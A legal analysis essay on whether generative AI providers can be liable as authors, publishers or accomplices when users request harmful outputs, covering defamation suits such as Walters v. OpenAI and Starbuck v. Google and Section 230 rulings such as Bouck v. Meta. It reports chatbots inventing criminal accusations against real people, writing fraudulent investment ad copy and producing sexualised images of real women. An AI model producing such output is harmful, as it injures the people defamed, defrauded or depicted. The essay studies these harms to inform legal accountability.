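# Accomplice Liability of Generative AI Providers for Harm Their Users Request

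## Who does what when a user asks a model for something harmful

Accomplice liability makes a person responsible for someone else's wrong because they helped or encouraged it. The lookout in a bank robbery is liable as an accomplice, and so is whoever supplied the gun. With generative AI, the question arises when a user asks a model for something harmful, the model produces it, and a third person is harmed. Ordinary law can deal with the user. It is much less settled when the provider, the company that trains or operates the model and offers it to users, is also liable. The provider might be liable as the maker of the output (the text, image, code or action that the model produced) or as an accomplice of the user who asked for it.

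A lot depends on what the user asked for. Three requests bring out the range.

In the *attack question*, a user planning violence asks when a particular public place is busiest and how a particular gun works. The questions don't reveal the plan, and a tourist or a crime novelist could ask the same ones. Plaintiffs make allegations of this kind in the lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

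In the *scam advertisement*, a user asks for an advertisement in which a named celebrity promises that an investment will double within a month. The promise is a sign of fraud because no honest seller can make it, although the celebrity might conceivably have agreed to appear. Bouck v. Meta, a US suit, concerns investment-fraud advertisements.

In the *sexual image* case, a user uploads a photograph of a real woman and asks for a sexualised picture of her, as users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, did in large numbers at the start of 2026. The picture is itself most of the harm. It injures the woman as soon as it circulates, and arguably as soon as it exists, whereas the answer to the attack question injures nobody until the user acts on it. The only fact missing from the request is whether she consented.

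### The path of a request

The provider's staff choose the training data and adjust the model's behaviour with further training long before any user types a request. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company tries to train ChatGPT to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence, while still answering neutral questions about violence without detailed operational instructions. The attack question, as worded, is neutral, so the company has in effect decided in advance to answer questions like it, though nobody made that decision with this particular user in mind.

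Standing instructions come next and apply to every conversation on a service. Either the provider or another firm that has built the model into its own product may write them. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a practitioners' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, calls such a firm an "integrator" and gives the example of a bank that puts another company's model into a customer-service chatbot. The bank can tell its assistant not to discuss guns, while the maker of an image app can invite nudity.

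The user alone chooses the prompt's subject and wording, decides what to withhold, and can rephrase it after a refusal.

The model then generates a reply without any employee reading the prompt first. The provider chose the system and the user prompted it, but no person chose the words of the reply, and the same prompt may well produce a different reply next time.

After the model generates an output, the provider can still filter it and block, for example, a nude picture made from an uploaded photograph. A provider that hosts its model can also log prompts and outputs and search them for signs of misuse. At OpenAI, automated tools pass suspicious accounts to trained reviewers, who read the surrounding conversation. The company bans users who break its rules on violence, and it notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to others. Review is the first point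 at which a person at the provider may learn what the user is doing. For the attack question it may be the only point, because a message that looks harmless alone can look dangerous alongside the user's other conversations.

After the model produces its output, the user normally carries out the last step, such as going to a place, buying advertising space or sending a picture to others. But if the service has a button for publishing outputs, or if the model can send messages and place orders itself, part of that step happens inside the provider's system.

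The legal weight of these choices is easiest to see in German criminal law, where Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, went through them one at a time. The team of prosecutors, legal scholars and computer scientists took a hypothetical request for realistic child sexual abuse imagery and varied about a dozen features of the system. The user was the main offender throughout. The person responsible for the model could be guilty of aiding the user, and how likely that was moved with the design:

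- State-of-the-art safeguards made aiding and abetting unlikely, while missing or outdated ones could show that the person responsible had accepted the risk.
- Storing the material did not create liability by itself, but anyone who came to know of it had to remove or block it without delay.
- Knowingly selling stored material could turn the helper into a main offender.
- For a model that users download, the safeguards had to be in place at the moment of download, since control ends there. For a hosted model the test came round again with every request.

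This is expert opinion on hypothetical cases, and no court judgment supports it. It also concerns images that are criminal in themselves, so it applies better to the sexual image than to the attack question.

### Telephone company, web host, bookshop, ghostwriter

Courts have long dealt with businesses that stand between a wrongdoer and a victim, and a generative AI provider partly resembles several of them. A telephone company carries its callers' words and has no say in them. A web host stores whatever its customers upload, but it can look at a page and take it down after a complaint. A bookshop chooses its stock, but other people wrote the books and every customer gets the same text. A ghostwriter writes new text to a client's order and usually understands the order before starting.

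A provider serves everyone automatically, as a telephone company does, and keeps records, as a host does. Like a bookseller, it decides in advance what kinds of material to offer. Its model also writes new material to order, as only the ghostwriter does among the four. But the provider lacks the ghostwriter's understanding at the time of writing. A human ghostwriter who drafted the scam advertisement would have read the brief and seen the fraud, whereas very often no one at the provider has read the request or the output.

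Two American prosecutions show why this mixture is awkward. In 2014 the Justice Department charged the courier FedEx over its shipments for illegal online pharmacies, then dropped the case four days into the trial. In 2018 it charged the people behind Backpage, a classified-advertising site whose staff had edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past moderation. Two officers pleaded guilty and a jury convicted three others. Just Security attributes the difference partly to how detailed the help was and partly to whether the business treated criminals like any other customer. Both factors favored FedEx and counted against Backpage, but they can conflict for an AI provider. A model that writes a scam advertisement gives help as detailed as Backpage's, but offers it to everyone on the same terms, as FedEx did.

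### The vocabulary of liability

In a civil case the injured person sues, usually for money. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, has to meet a higher standard of proof, and asks the court to punish. Fraud can lead to both kinds of case. American prosecutors can charge a company for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work and partly for its benefit. German criminal law applies only to human beings, so prosecutors there would have to charge whoever is legally responsible for the company.

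Liability is direct when people answer for their own wrong and secondary when they answer for someone else's. Many claims against providers are direct. A suit over careless design or a defective product is about what the provider itself did, even if the defect caused injury through a user's crime. In an accomplice claim, which is secondary, the user is the principal, the person who commits the wrong, and the provider is the accessory. Americans call this aiding and abetting in both criminal law and tort, the law of civil wrongs.

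In *R v Jogee*, Hughes and Toulson (2016) explained for the UK Supreme Court that an accessory is guilty of the same offence as the principal, so a person who funds a bank robbery is as guilty as those at the scene. English prosecutors need not prove that the accessory's help changed the outcome, which would often be impossible.

Three elements do most of the work in deciding who counts as an accessory, and courts weigh them differently from one country to the next and between civil and criminal cases:

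- Substantial assistance is help significant enough to make the helper answerable for the wrong.
- Knowledge is awareness of the wrong, and knowing of one user's plan differs from knowing that some users will misuse the service.
- Purpose is wanting the wrong to happen, as against merely knowing that it will.

### Why helpers need a rule of their own

The law needs a separate doctrine for helpers because the principal's free choice makes it hard to hold a helper liable simply for causing the harm. *Reckless Complicity* (Kadish, 1997) illustrates this with two cases. In the first, a motorist with bald tyres skids on a mountain road and kills a hitchhiker. The accident also needed a rainstorm, a frost and a person at the roadside, yet nobody thinks the motorist less to blame because of them. In the second, a father lends his car keys to a reckless son who cannot drive, and the son kills someone.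 Most people blame the father less than the son. When harm comes about through another person's decision, lawyers tend to treat it as that person's doing. Accessory liability allows courts to hold the helper responsible as well, but in Kadish's account only if the helper made the principal's crime their own by intentionally helping with it.

Capps (2024), in *Rethinking Accomplice Liability*, lays out the reasoning in steps in order to attack it. A principal who is morally responsible chose freely. Earlier events do not predetermine a free choice. If nothing predetermined the choice, nothing caused it. So the helper did not cause the crime, and a court that judged helpers only by what they themselves caused would have to acquit them. The legal philosopher Michael Moore rejects the second step because he thinks a choice can be both free and determined, which philosophers still dispute. Capps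 makes a more modest objection that is stronger for legal purposes, which is that the argument treats contributing causes as if they had to be sufficient. A free choice can have many contributing causes, and criminal courts have never required more than a contribution. Capps would therefore abolish the doctrine and judge helpers by their own conduct and state of mind. Kadish admits that he finds the traditional outlook deeply ingrained but not rationally convincing.

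The dispute affects the three requests unevenly. In the attack question, the user freely decides to commit the shooting after receiving the answer, so on the traditional view the provider did not cause it. On Capps's view, the answer might count as one contributing cause among many, and liability would then depend almost entirely on what people at the provider knew and intended. With the sexual image, the user's free choice comes earlier, in making the request, and the provider's system then produces the image, so little or nothing separates the output from the harm.

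### Whose content, and whose wrong

People often ask whether AI companies are "responsible for" what their chatbots produce, which merges two separate questions: whether the output is the provider's own content, and whether the provider took part in the user's wrong. "Co-author" is a handy word for a provider whose own contribution makes it answerable on either ground, but it is not a legal term, and it doesn't show which ground the speaker means.

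The attack question shows that a reply can be the provider's content without making the provider a participant in the crime. The user typed a short inquiry and the model composed the reply, so the reply is the provider's content far more than the user's. Even if a court agreed, that would not establish participation in the shooting, since the reply consisted of public facts, the user concealed the plan, and nobody at the company knew of it. Conversely, whoever funded the bank robbery is guilty despite having written nothing. If a provider's reviewers had read a user's plan for an attack and the company knowingly went on helping, it might be an accessory even though the user had written every incriminating word.

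In the United States the content question matters mainly because of Section 230, a 1996 statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*, points out that these categories fit generative AI badly, because the user did not write the output, the developer did not produce the specific reply, and the model is not a legal person. A White House framework of March 2026 recommends that states not make developers liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models. If enacted, this would settle much of the participation question but leave the content question unresolved. Tran doubts that the law can keep developers' conduct separate from users' conduct, since design and user input together produce the output, and a state rule requiring safeguards can look like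 a penalty for what users do.

Providers' terms of service make users responsible for outputs. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) describes an absurd consequence of this: if a model systematically defamed a public figure, the users who received the defamatory replies would be liable. The terms are in any case a contract between provider and user, which the woman in the sexual image never signed. They can even count against the provider. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues argue that a clause forbidding abusive images may serve as evidence that the operator foresaw them.

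Few courts have ruled on these questions. By early September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 suits over consumer harm and deaths, 30 of them newly filed over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*). Edelson PC (2026), a law firm that represents many of the plaintiffs, lists suits over suicide, homicide, stalking and mass violence. Most of the claims it describes allege the provider's own fault, such as negligence or defective design, but its Tumbler Ridge complaints also allege aiding and abetting. One of the few cases to reach a decision is Walters v. OpenAI, a defamation suit over a falsehood ChatGPT had invented, which OpenAI won.

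## Author, publisher, distributor or conduit

Walters lost in Georgia under defamation law, the part of tort law that deals with false statements that damage a reputation. Defamation law has the most detailed judge-made rules on who is liable for words that pass through several parties, so most arguments about whether an output is the provider's own content borrow from it.

### Four roles

The Restatement (Second) of Torts is a summary of case law by the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, professors and practising lawyers. It isn't a statute, but many American state courts follow it. It defines publication more broadly than everyday usage does, as communication "intentionally or by a negligent act to one other than the person defamed", a passage the law professor Eugene Volokh quotes in *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*. A private letter qualifies, and on Volokh's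 reading so does a chatbot's reply to a single user.

An author publishes a libel by showing it to somebody. Under section 578 of the Restatement, anyone who repeats it is liable as if they had published it first, so a newspaper is liable for its advertisements as well as its reporting. That liability used to be strict. In Peck v. Tribune Co. (1909), the Chicago Tribune ran a whisky advertisement that put a woman's portrait beside the name of a nurse who praised the drink. The woman was not a nurse and did not drink. Justice Holmes held for the US Supreme Court that the newspaper's mistake was no excuse. Since 1964 the Court has required plaintiffs to prove fault. Private individuals must generally show that the publisher was at least negligent about the truth, while public figures must show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded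 whether it was.

A distributor only delivers or transmits what a third person has published. Under section 581, distributors are liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that the material is defamatory. In the classic case, Emmens v Pottle (1885), the English Court of Appeal cleared newspaper sellers who had not known, and had no reason to suspect, that an issue they sold contained a libel.

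A conduit provides equipment or carries messages without influencing their content. In Anderson v. New York Telephone Co. (1974), a preacher used leased telephone equipment to play recorded accusations against Anderson to anyone who dialled in. The company left the lines running after Anderson complained, but New York's highest court held that the company had not published the accusations.

A complaint therefore has a different effect in each role. It can make a bookseller liable for the next copy sold, but it made no difference to the telephone company, and the Tribune was liable without one.

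### CompuServe and Prodigy

Two New York cases from the 1990s applied these roles to online services. In Cubby v. CompuServe (1991), a newsletter on one of CompuServe's forums called a competitor's product a scam. An outside contractor ran the forum, and CompuServe did not review the newsletter before it went online. The federal judge compared the service to a library or newsstand and applied the distributor's standard. CompuServe won because there was no evidence that it knew or had reason to know of the statements.

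Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy (1995) reached the opposite result. An anonymous user of a Prodigy bulletin board had accused a securities firm of fraud. Prodigy advertised itself as a family service, issued content guidelines, screened posts for offensive words with software and appointed board leaders who could delete messages. The state judge held that these choices made Prodigy a publisher, even though it could not have read the tens of thousands of messages its users posted each day. A service that moderated its boards thus faced more liability than one that didn't, and in 1996 Congress replaced the rule for online services with Section 230.

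By the Prodigy judge's reasoning, a generative AI provider that trains its model to refuse requests and filters the results strongly resembles a publisher. But in both cases another person had written the post, and that fact is missing here. Section 581 protects someone who passes on what "a third person" published, so a provider that wants the distributor's standard has to identify that third person.

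### The argument that the provider is the author

The case for treating the provider as author or publisher has three premises:

1. The words did not exist before the model generated them.
2. The provider built and tuned the system that chose them.
3. The provider delivers them to the user as its own service.

If all three hold, nobody published the words before the provider did, and the provider is in the same position as the Tribune was. *Large Libel Models?* (Volokh, 2023) is the best-known defence of this position. Volokh accepts that the result could have significant drawbacks, partly because lay juries would have to judge technical claims about which designs are feasible.

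A search engine mostly shows text that already exists on someone else's page, whereas a model can produce an accusation that appears nowhere else. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, report that an older version of ChatGPT falsely said Lemley, a law professor, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They guess that the model linked him to the subject because of academic articles on it. Providers can answer that a model only remixes its training data. Baughman (2026), in *Defamation by chatbot*, borrows Volokh's reply that people also rearrange words they have met before, and this doesn't excuse their libels. Baughman is one of Starbuck's lawyers in the Google case, so this is advocacy, but the reply is a good one. The provider's answer is stronger when a model quotes a retrieved page word for word, since the page's owner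 is then a real third party.

Because the output is new, the provider is not its distributor, but its author could still be either the provider or the user. A letter typed on a typewriter is also new, and people don't sue the typewriter's manufacturer over its contents.

A typist chooses every word a typewriter produces, but the user of a generative model chooses only a subject and perhaps a style. The system the provider built supplies the rest, much as a ghostwriter would. The obvious objection to this comparison is that a ghostwriter means something by the words, and nobody at the provider does.

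Scholars have made that objection in several ways. In *AI and Defamation*, Grimmelmann calls Dan Burk's *Asemic Defamation* (2024) the most pungent argument that outputs are not meaningful enough to defame anyone. Peter Salib, a law professor writing about free speech, argues that outputs do not communicate their creators' thoughts, just as a child's speech does not express its parents' thoughts. Henderson and colleagues note that courts in copyright cases have treated the user of automatic software, rather than its operator, as the one who acts. They still expect courts to regard the company's design of the system as a voluntary act, although no employee decides how to answer a particular prompt.

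Volokh answers the argument from meaninglessness by pointing to how readers treat the output. As John Goldberg of Harvard summarises it in his Jotwell review of the article, people might discount a document typed by monkeys, but they use chatbots because the answers have become increasingly reliable. Defamation law has long asked what a reasonable reader would understand, so Burk's point about the machine doesn't obviously help the provider. The fact that some courts deny copyright in AI-generated work doesn't help either, because someone can be liable for circulating a libel without owning the copyright in it.

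The absence of a human choice matters a lot when a court considers fault, because negligence and actual malice depend on what people at the company did and knew. A provider may therefore not be liable for an output even if the output counts as its own statement.

A hosted chatbot's provider delivers the outputs as its own service. The chatbot runs on the provider's computers and replies under the provider's name, whereas a typewriter manufacturer is not involved when someone writes a letter. Search engines also deliver results under their own name, but each result points to another publisher whom the reader can judge and the victim can sue. When users download a model and run it themselves, the provider largely does not deliver the outputs as a service, so it looks more like the typewriter manufacturer.

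Ghostwriting is a harder comparison. A ghostwriter hands the draft to a client, who publishes it as the client's own, and providers try to set up the same arrangement through their terms of service. The comparison fits a user who orders a speech, but not one who asks what crimes a neighbour has committed and believes the answer, because that user is the reader. Salib makes the related point that a reply isn't the asker's speech, just as a human's answer wouldn't be, but also reports that Cass Sunstein, another law professor, treats outputs as the protected speech of users.

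For ordinary factual questions to a hosted model, the argument looks sound, and the provider is better described as a publisher than as a distributor or conduit. Goldberg largely agrees with Volokh but expects many plaintiffs to lose. A job applicant whose prospective employer received a false answer would have a strong claim. But someone who only learns that a certain prompt produces a libel may never find out who else saw it.

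### Walters and Starbuck

Walters shows that a court may need to decide little of this. The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a law firm's case summary, ChatGPT gave an accurate summary when Riehl pasted in parts of the complaint. When he gave it a link instead, its output stated that it could not open documents. After repeated attempts, it produced an account in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was the foundation's treasurer and had embezzled its money. Riehl knew within about an hour and a half that this was false.

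In May 2025 the Georgia court gave OpenAI summary judgment, a ruling without trial after both sides have gathered evidence, on three independent grounds:

- The output had no defamatory meaning, because a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact. ChatGPT had warned that it couldn't read the document, OpenAI's disclaimers warned of errors, and Riehl did not believe the accusation.
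- Walters had not shown fault. There was no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently, and OpenAI's expert testified without rebuttal that its efforts against such errors led the industry. As a public figure on gun rights, Walters also needed actual malice.
- Walters had admitted to suffering no damage, and had never asked for a correction, which Georgia law requires before punitive damages.

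The court rejected Walters's argument that releasing a product known to invent facts was itself negligent, saying this would amount to strict liability. In *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Walters (2025) also used the disclaimers against OpenAI, calling it "the high-tech equivalent of the neighborhood gossip" who spreads a story while admitting it may be untrue, but that argument failed too.

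The judge held OpenAI to the standard of a reasonable publisher, and so seems to have assumed that it was one without analysing the question. OpenAI had argued earlier, in a failed motion to dismiss, that ChatGPT's output is not publication at all, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. The ruling is a weak precedent because it comes from a trial court and concerns one sceptical reader and a plaintiff with no losses. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, thinks the case was too weak to teach much, and points out that a company as large as OpenAI largely sets the industry standard by which the court judged it. Henderson and colleagues had doubted that disclaimers would usually work, since they matter only if they lead the user to understand that the output is untrue.

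Starbuck v. Google differs mainly in that the plaintiff complained to the company before the outputs at issue appeared. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's chatbots began inventing accusations against him in 2023. He raised the matter publicly with Google that December and wrote to the company on 31 July and 12 August 2025. The suit concerns 22 outputs from 14 August to 17 October 2025, including invented allegations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. Google does not contend that any of them is true.

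In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court denied Google's motion to dismiss in full on 24 July 2026. She held that Starbuck had adequately alleged publication, actual malice and damages. On publication, the complaint relied on two people who had approached Starbuck about the claims and on the chatbot's statement that it had given falsehoods to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that Starbuck could not call the system a fabricator and then rely on its output. Adams accepted that the figure might be true, because a Delaware complaint need only describe something possible, a lower bar than the one in federal court. The claim that the chatbot had admitted to an engineered political bias survived under the same standard. A chatbot's account of its own logs and design is weak evidence, and Starbuck will need something better at trial.

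The two letters are more substantial. Volokh had argued that a jury could find actual malice if a company received good evidence of a specific falsehood, was able to fix it and did nothing. Adams treated that as a possible version of events, but noted that nobody had shown the court the letters. Starbuck will have to show that the individuals responsible for the outputs had the required state of mind, not just that someone in the company knew. Adams also left for later whether disclaimers would have stopped reasonable readers from believing the chatbot, and distinguished Walters because it was decided on a full record.

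The largest question, whether an AI output can be defamatory, remains open. Google assumed for this motion that it can, so Adams expressly took no position on whether such claims are viable. The ruling allows the case to proceed to discovery, where each side must disclose evidence, but does not hold that Google defamed anyone.

### Why a defendant might leave Section 230 alone

OpenAI won Walters without invoking Section 230, and Adams's opinion on Google's motion does not discuss it. Online services usually raise the statute early to avoid the cost of discovery, but the defence works only if someone else provided the information, so raising it requires a court to decide whose content an output is. If the provider loses on that point, later plaintiffs can cite the ruling. A provider can leave the question undecided by winning on another ground, such as that the reader wasn't fooled.

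Tran adds that providers also want courts to regard outputs as protected speech, and a ruling that they are not speech could undo protection under both the First Amendment and Section 230. A company will also find it awkward to claim the output as its own expression under the First Amendment while attributing the same words to somebody else under Section 230. No company has confirmed this reasoning, and OpenAI had little need of another defence in Walters because the facts were so favourable to it.

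### Australia and England

The High Court of Australia has defined publication more broadly than American courts usually do. In Fairfax Media v Voller (2021), news companies posted stories about Dylan Voller, a former youth detainee, on their Facebook pages, and members of the public added comments that Voller called defamatory. The court held by five to two that the companies had published the comments, because running the pages had facilitated and encouraged them. The companies did not need to know of a comment or intend it to appear. The ruling decided only the question of publication and left defences for later.

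A year later, in Google v Defteros (2022), the same court set a limit. A search for the name of George Defteros, a Melbourne lawyer, returned a link to an old newspaper article. The justices held, by the same margin, that Google had not published the article, because a link only helps a reader find what someone else has published. Google had not written the article or encouraged anyone to read it.

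An AI-generated answer falls on the Voller side of that line. The provider invites questions, and the reply itself contains the accusation, so the user does not have to visit another site to read it.

English law gives providers a stronger argument that they are not publishers. In Metropolitan International Schools v Designtechnica (2009), Google's search results displayed an extract from a web forum that called a company's training courses a scam. Mr Justice Eady held that Google was not a publisher because its software had produced the extract automatically, in response to words the searcher had chosen. Read broadly, that reasoning would also cover a chatbot. But the extract copied somebody else's post, and Eady had no reason to consider software that composes the accusation itself. Wills (2024) compares English and Canadian law in *Libel via Language Models* and warns that small differences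 between old decisions may have large consequences once models generate the text.

### When the user wants the falsehood

Nobody wanted the errors in these cases. Riehl, for example, wanted a summary, and an accurate one would have served him better. The analysis is different when a user asks for a falsehood, because that user already knows the reply is false when it arrives.

Henderson and colleagues work through four prompts about an imaginary man, Brian Lee. If a user asks about Lee, or what crimes he has committed, and the model invents a robbery, the provider has produced a false factual claim. If the user asks for a story about a robber of that name, the user knows it is fiction, and the reply defames nobody. If the user then posts the story as news, the user publishes the lie. The difficult case is when the user asks for factual support for the argument that Lee committed a robbery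 on a particular night. The user might believe the accusation or want propaganda, and the provider can't tell which from the prompt.

The scam advertisement resembles the story about Lee. The fraudster knows that the celebrity promised nothing, so the model's reply deceives no one. The lie causes harm when the fraudster buys advertising space. In the whisky case, the provider would now be the copywriter who drafted the distiller's advertisement, not the Tribune. A copywriter can still be liable, especially since advertisements are meant for the public and nobody could expect this one to stay with the client. But the claim now depends on what the copywriter knew about the client's plans, which effectively makes it an accomplice claim.

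The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) would release the provider from liability and treat the user as the speaker when the user expressly asks for a fabrication. That is reasonable for libel, where the harm depends on someone believing the statement. It doesn't carry over to the sexual image, which humiliates the woman even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake. The publisher rules have almost no bearing on the attack question, because the answer is accurate and doesn't concern anyone's reputation.

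How the user obtained the output also matters. In *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026), the law professor Jess Miers says providers at least partly create what their models generate, but finds it hard to justify liability when a company had reasonable safeguards and the user deliberately bypassed them. Henderson and colleagues similarly think it makes more sense to blame users the more elaborately they manipulate the model. Neither argument applies much when a model writes a scam advertisement at the first plain request.

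## Section 230 and the provider that helps create content

OpenAI and Google did not raise Section 230 in the defamation cases against them. Meta did raise it when defrauded investors sued over advertisements that its AI tools had allegedly helped scammers write, but the judge refused to apply it. That ruling is probably the closest an American court has come to deciding whose content AI-generated text is.

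### The words of the statute

The core protection is a single sentence, subsection (c)(1). It covers any "provider or user of an interactive computer service", and it forbids courts to treat one as the "publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". The U.S. Code's *Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of information on the internet. A defendant who relies on the statute therefore has to show that:

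- it provides or uses an interactive computer service, which broadly means one that gives many users access to a server;
- the claim would treat it as the publisher or speaker of the information;
- somebody else provided that information.

A hosted chatbot easily counts as an interactive computer service. A model that people download and run on their own machines may not, because its users never connect to the company's server. Whether a claim treats the defendant as a publisher depends on the duty the defendant allegedly breached. If the defendant could have met that duty only by monitoring what users posted, the statute bars the claim, so plaintiffs who sue over careless product design try to rely on a different duty.

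Section 230's requirement that somebody else provided the information is the hardest one for generative AI providers to meet, because the statute's definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in part" for creating the information. Two parties can be responsible for the same sentence, so a service that helped create it can't claim immunity merely because a user helped too.

### Zeran, Roommates.com and neutral tools

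The Fourth Circuit, the first federal appeals court to interpret the statute, read it broadly in Zeran v. America Online (1997). In 1995 an anonymous AOL user advertised T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with the ads. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL, which he said removed the posts slowly and did nothing to stop new ones. At common law, AOL could have been liable as a distributor that knew about the libel. The court held that distributor liability is only a form of publisher liability and that the statute rules out both. The judges feared that a service that became liable once notified would delete whatever anyone complained about. If that rule covered chatbots, Robby Starbuck's letters to Google would not help him hold it liable.

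AOL had written none of the posts, so Zeran left open how much a service can do before the content becomes partly its own. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, addressed that question in Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com (2008). The site matched people looking for shared housing. It required subscribers to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they would bring children, using menus of fixed answers, and it filtered listings by those answers. Housing groups sued for discrimination. The court held that Section 230 did not protect the compulsory questions or the filtering, because the site itself had created the allegedly unlawful element. Section 230 did protect the site's open comments box, where subscribers wrote whatever they liked, some of it bigoted.

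The judges contrasted this with an ordinary search engine. Someone who searches for "white roommate" may be discriminating, but the search engine handles every query the same way and its operator has added nothing unlawful. The court therefore held that a service counts as a developer of unlawful content, and loses protection, if it "contributes materially" to whatever allegedly makes that content unlawful. An editor can correct the spelling of a user's post and stay protected, but loses protection by deleting "not" from "he did not steal the artwork". A service that loses this protection isn't necessarily liable. In 2012 the same court decided that housing law didn't cover the choice of a roommate, and the site won.

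Later defendants have relied heavily on the "neutral tool" idea, which the Roommates.com opinion also endorsed. In Goddard v. Google (2009), Google's keyword tool suggested the phrase "free ringtone" to advertisers, some of whom were allegedly tricking people into paid subscriptions. The judge protected Google because the advertisers decided whether to adopt the suggestion. In Marshall's Locksmith v. Google (2019), another appeals court protected map services that had converted scam locksmiths' false addresses into map pins, because the pins, though new, only translated what the scammers had supplied.

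### Generated text under the test

Providers have a serious argument for protection under Section 230. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, argue that a fraudster who uses an AI advertising tool brings the fraudulent idea, and that the tool works the same way for an honest business. The model's words also derive from text other people wrote, so a provider can compare its model with the map services. The statute has a category, "access software provider", for suppliers of tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content" or translate it. Derek Bambauer, a law professor, and Mihai Surdeanu, a computer scientist, concluded in *Authorbots* (2023) that Section 230 would protect services built on ChatGPT in many cases, and that this would generally be desirable.

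Goddard may be the providers' best precedent, because a chatbot's draft, like Google's suggestion, is something the user is free to reject. But Google suggested a two-word phrase for an advertisement that someone else was writing, while a chatbot can write the entire text.

Fitting the access software category helps a company show that it runs an interactive computer service, which is rarely in doubt for a hosted chatbot, but it doesn't establish that somebody else supplied the information. Justice Neil Gorsuch alluded to this category in February 2023, when the Supreme Court heard Gonzalez v. Google, a suit over YouTube's recommendations of Islamic State videos. He said that AI generates poetry and polemics, that such content "goes beyond picking, choosing, analyzing, or digesting content", and that the statute doesn't protect it. He was assuming this to set up a question about recommendations.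 The Court later sent the case back without deciding the Section 230 issue, since the plaintiffs' underlying claim looked likely to fail anyway.

Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote the statute, reached the same conclusion that year, telling The Washington Post that when ChatGPT creates content later challenged as illegal, "Section 230 will not be a defense", as Reason reports. His opinion, given 27 years after the vote, isn't evidence of what Congress meant, but it fits the text. Volokh has argued that a company sued over its own model's words isn't being held liable for someone else's information. Matt Perault, a technology policy scholar, took a similar view in *Section 230 Won't Protect ChatGPT* (2023).

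Section 230's definition of a content provider covers only a "person or entity", and a model is not a legal person. This weakens a possible argument that the chatbot is the "other" content provider and the company is its host.

Part of the disagreement comes from the material contribution test. The Roommates.com judges devised it to limit the word "development", because any website in some sense develops its users' posts by displaying them. The statutory definition also contains the word "creation", which needed no such limit. A model that composes a paragraph seems to create it in the ordinary sense, so the provider would lose protection even if it added nothing unlawful.

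The choice of test matters for the attack question. Visiting hours and an explanation of how a gun works are lawful information, so a court that applied the material contribution test to everything might find that the provider added nothing to the illegality. A court that asked only who created the answer would find that the provider created it. According to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, plaintiffs in the Florida State shooting case take the second approach, alleging that OpenAI is responsible for creating and developing the information behind ChatGPT's replies. The wording of the statute supports them, at least where the model doesn't simply copy a source.

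### Forrest and Bouck

Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire, sued Meta over Facebook advertisements in which scammers made him appear to endorse fraudulent cryptocurrency schemes. His complaint alleged that the scammers supplied only basic material and that Meta's Ads Manager software determined how the finished advertisements looked. In *Forrest v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California declined to dismiss the case under Section 230 because whether the software was neutral was a factual dispute.

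In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2026), investors went further and alleged that Meta's software wrote some of the lies. As Chief Judge Richard Seeborg summarized their allegations, scammers ran Facebook and Instagram ads that appeared to show Savita Subramanian, a well-known Bank of America strategist, and other finance celebrities promoting investment groups. People who clicked ended up in WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers urged them to buy shares in an obscure Chinese company, China Liberal Education Holdings. The scammers' partners secretly held 240 million shares and sold them as the victims bought. The price rose from $5.32 to $7.90 in about a week in January 2025, then fell to 15 cents. The plaintiffs put their losses above $300 million.

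They said Meta had contributed through three advertising tools, which the order of 24 March 2026 describes in passages that The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* reproduces:

- Flexible Format selects images, a layout and a platform for each viewer, according to what Meta predicts will perform best.
- Dynamic Creative mixes an advertiser's own pictures, text and video into personalised versions.
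- Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write variations of the text, alter images and add buttons, such as a link to a WhatsApp group.

A Reuters journalist had tested Advantage+ Creative by requesting an ad asking whether people were interested in making 10% weekly returns. The tool produced that and also wrote new copy inviting readers to "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system", though the reporter had mentioned no proven system. Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced such language without a scammer's prompting, but held that "that language is still the creation of Meta". Section 230 therefore did not bar the suit at that stage, and claims for aiding and abetting fraud, negligence and unjust enrichment went ahead. Seeborg also found that Meta might have known of the fraud.

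The reasoning is strongest for Advantage+ Creative. Flexible Format and Dynamic Creative mostly arrange material the advertiser already has, which is close to what courts had protected as neutral. Seeborg relied on Forrest for the idea that optimising an advertisement's appearance could be enough, but didn't need that idea because the complaint alleged that Meta's AI had written false statements.

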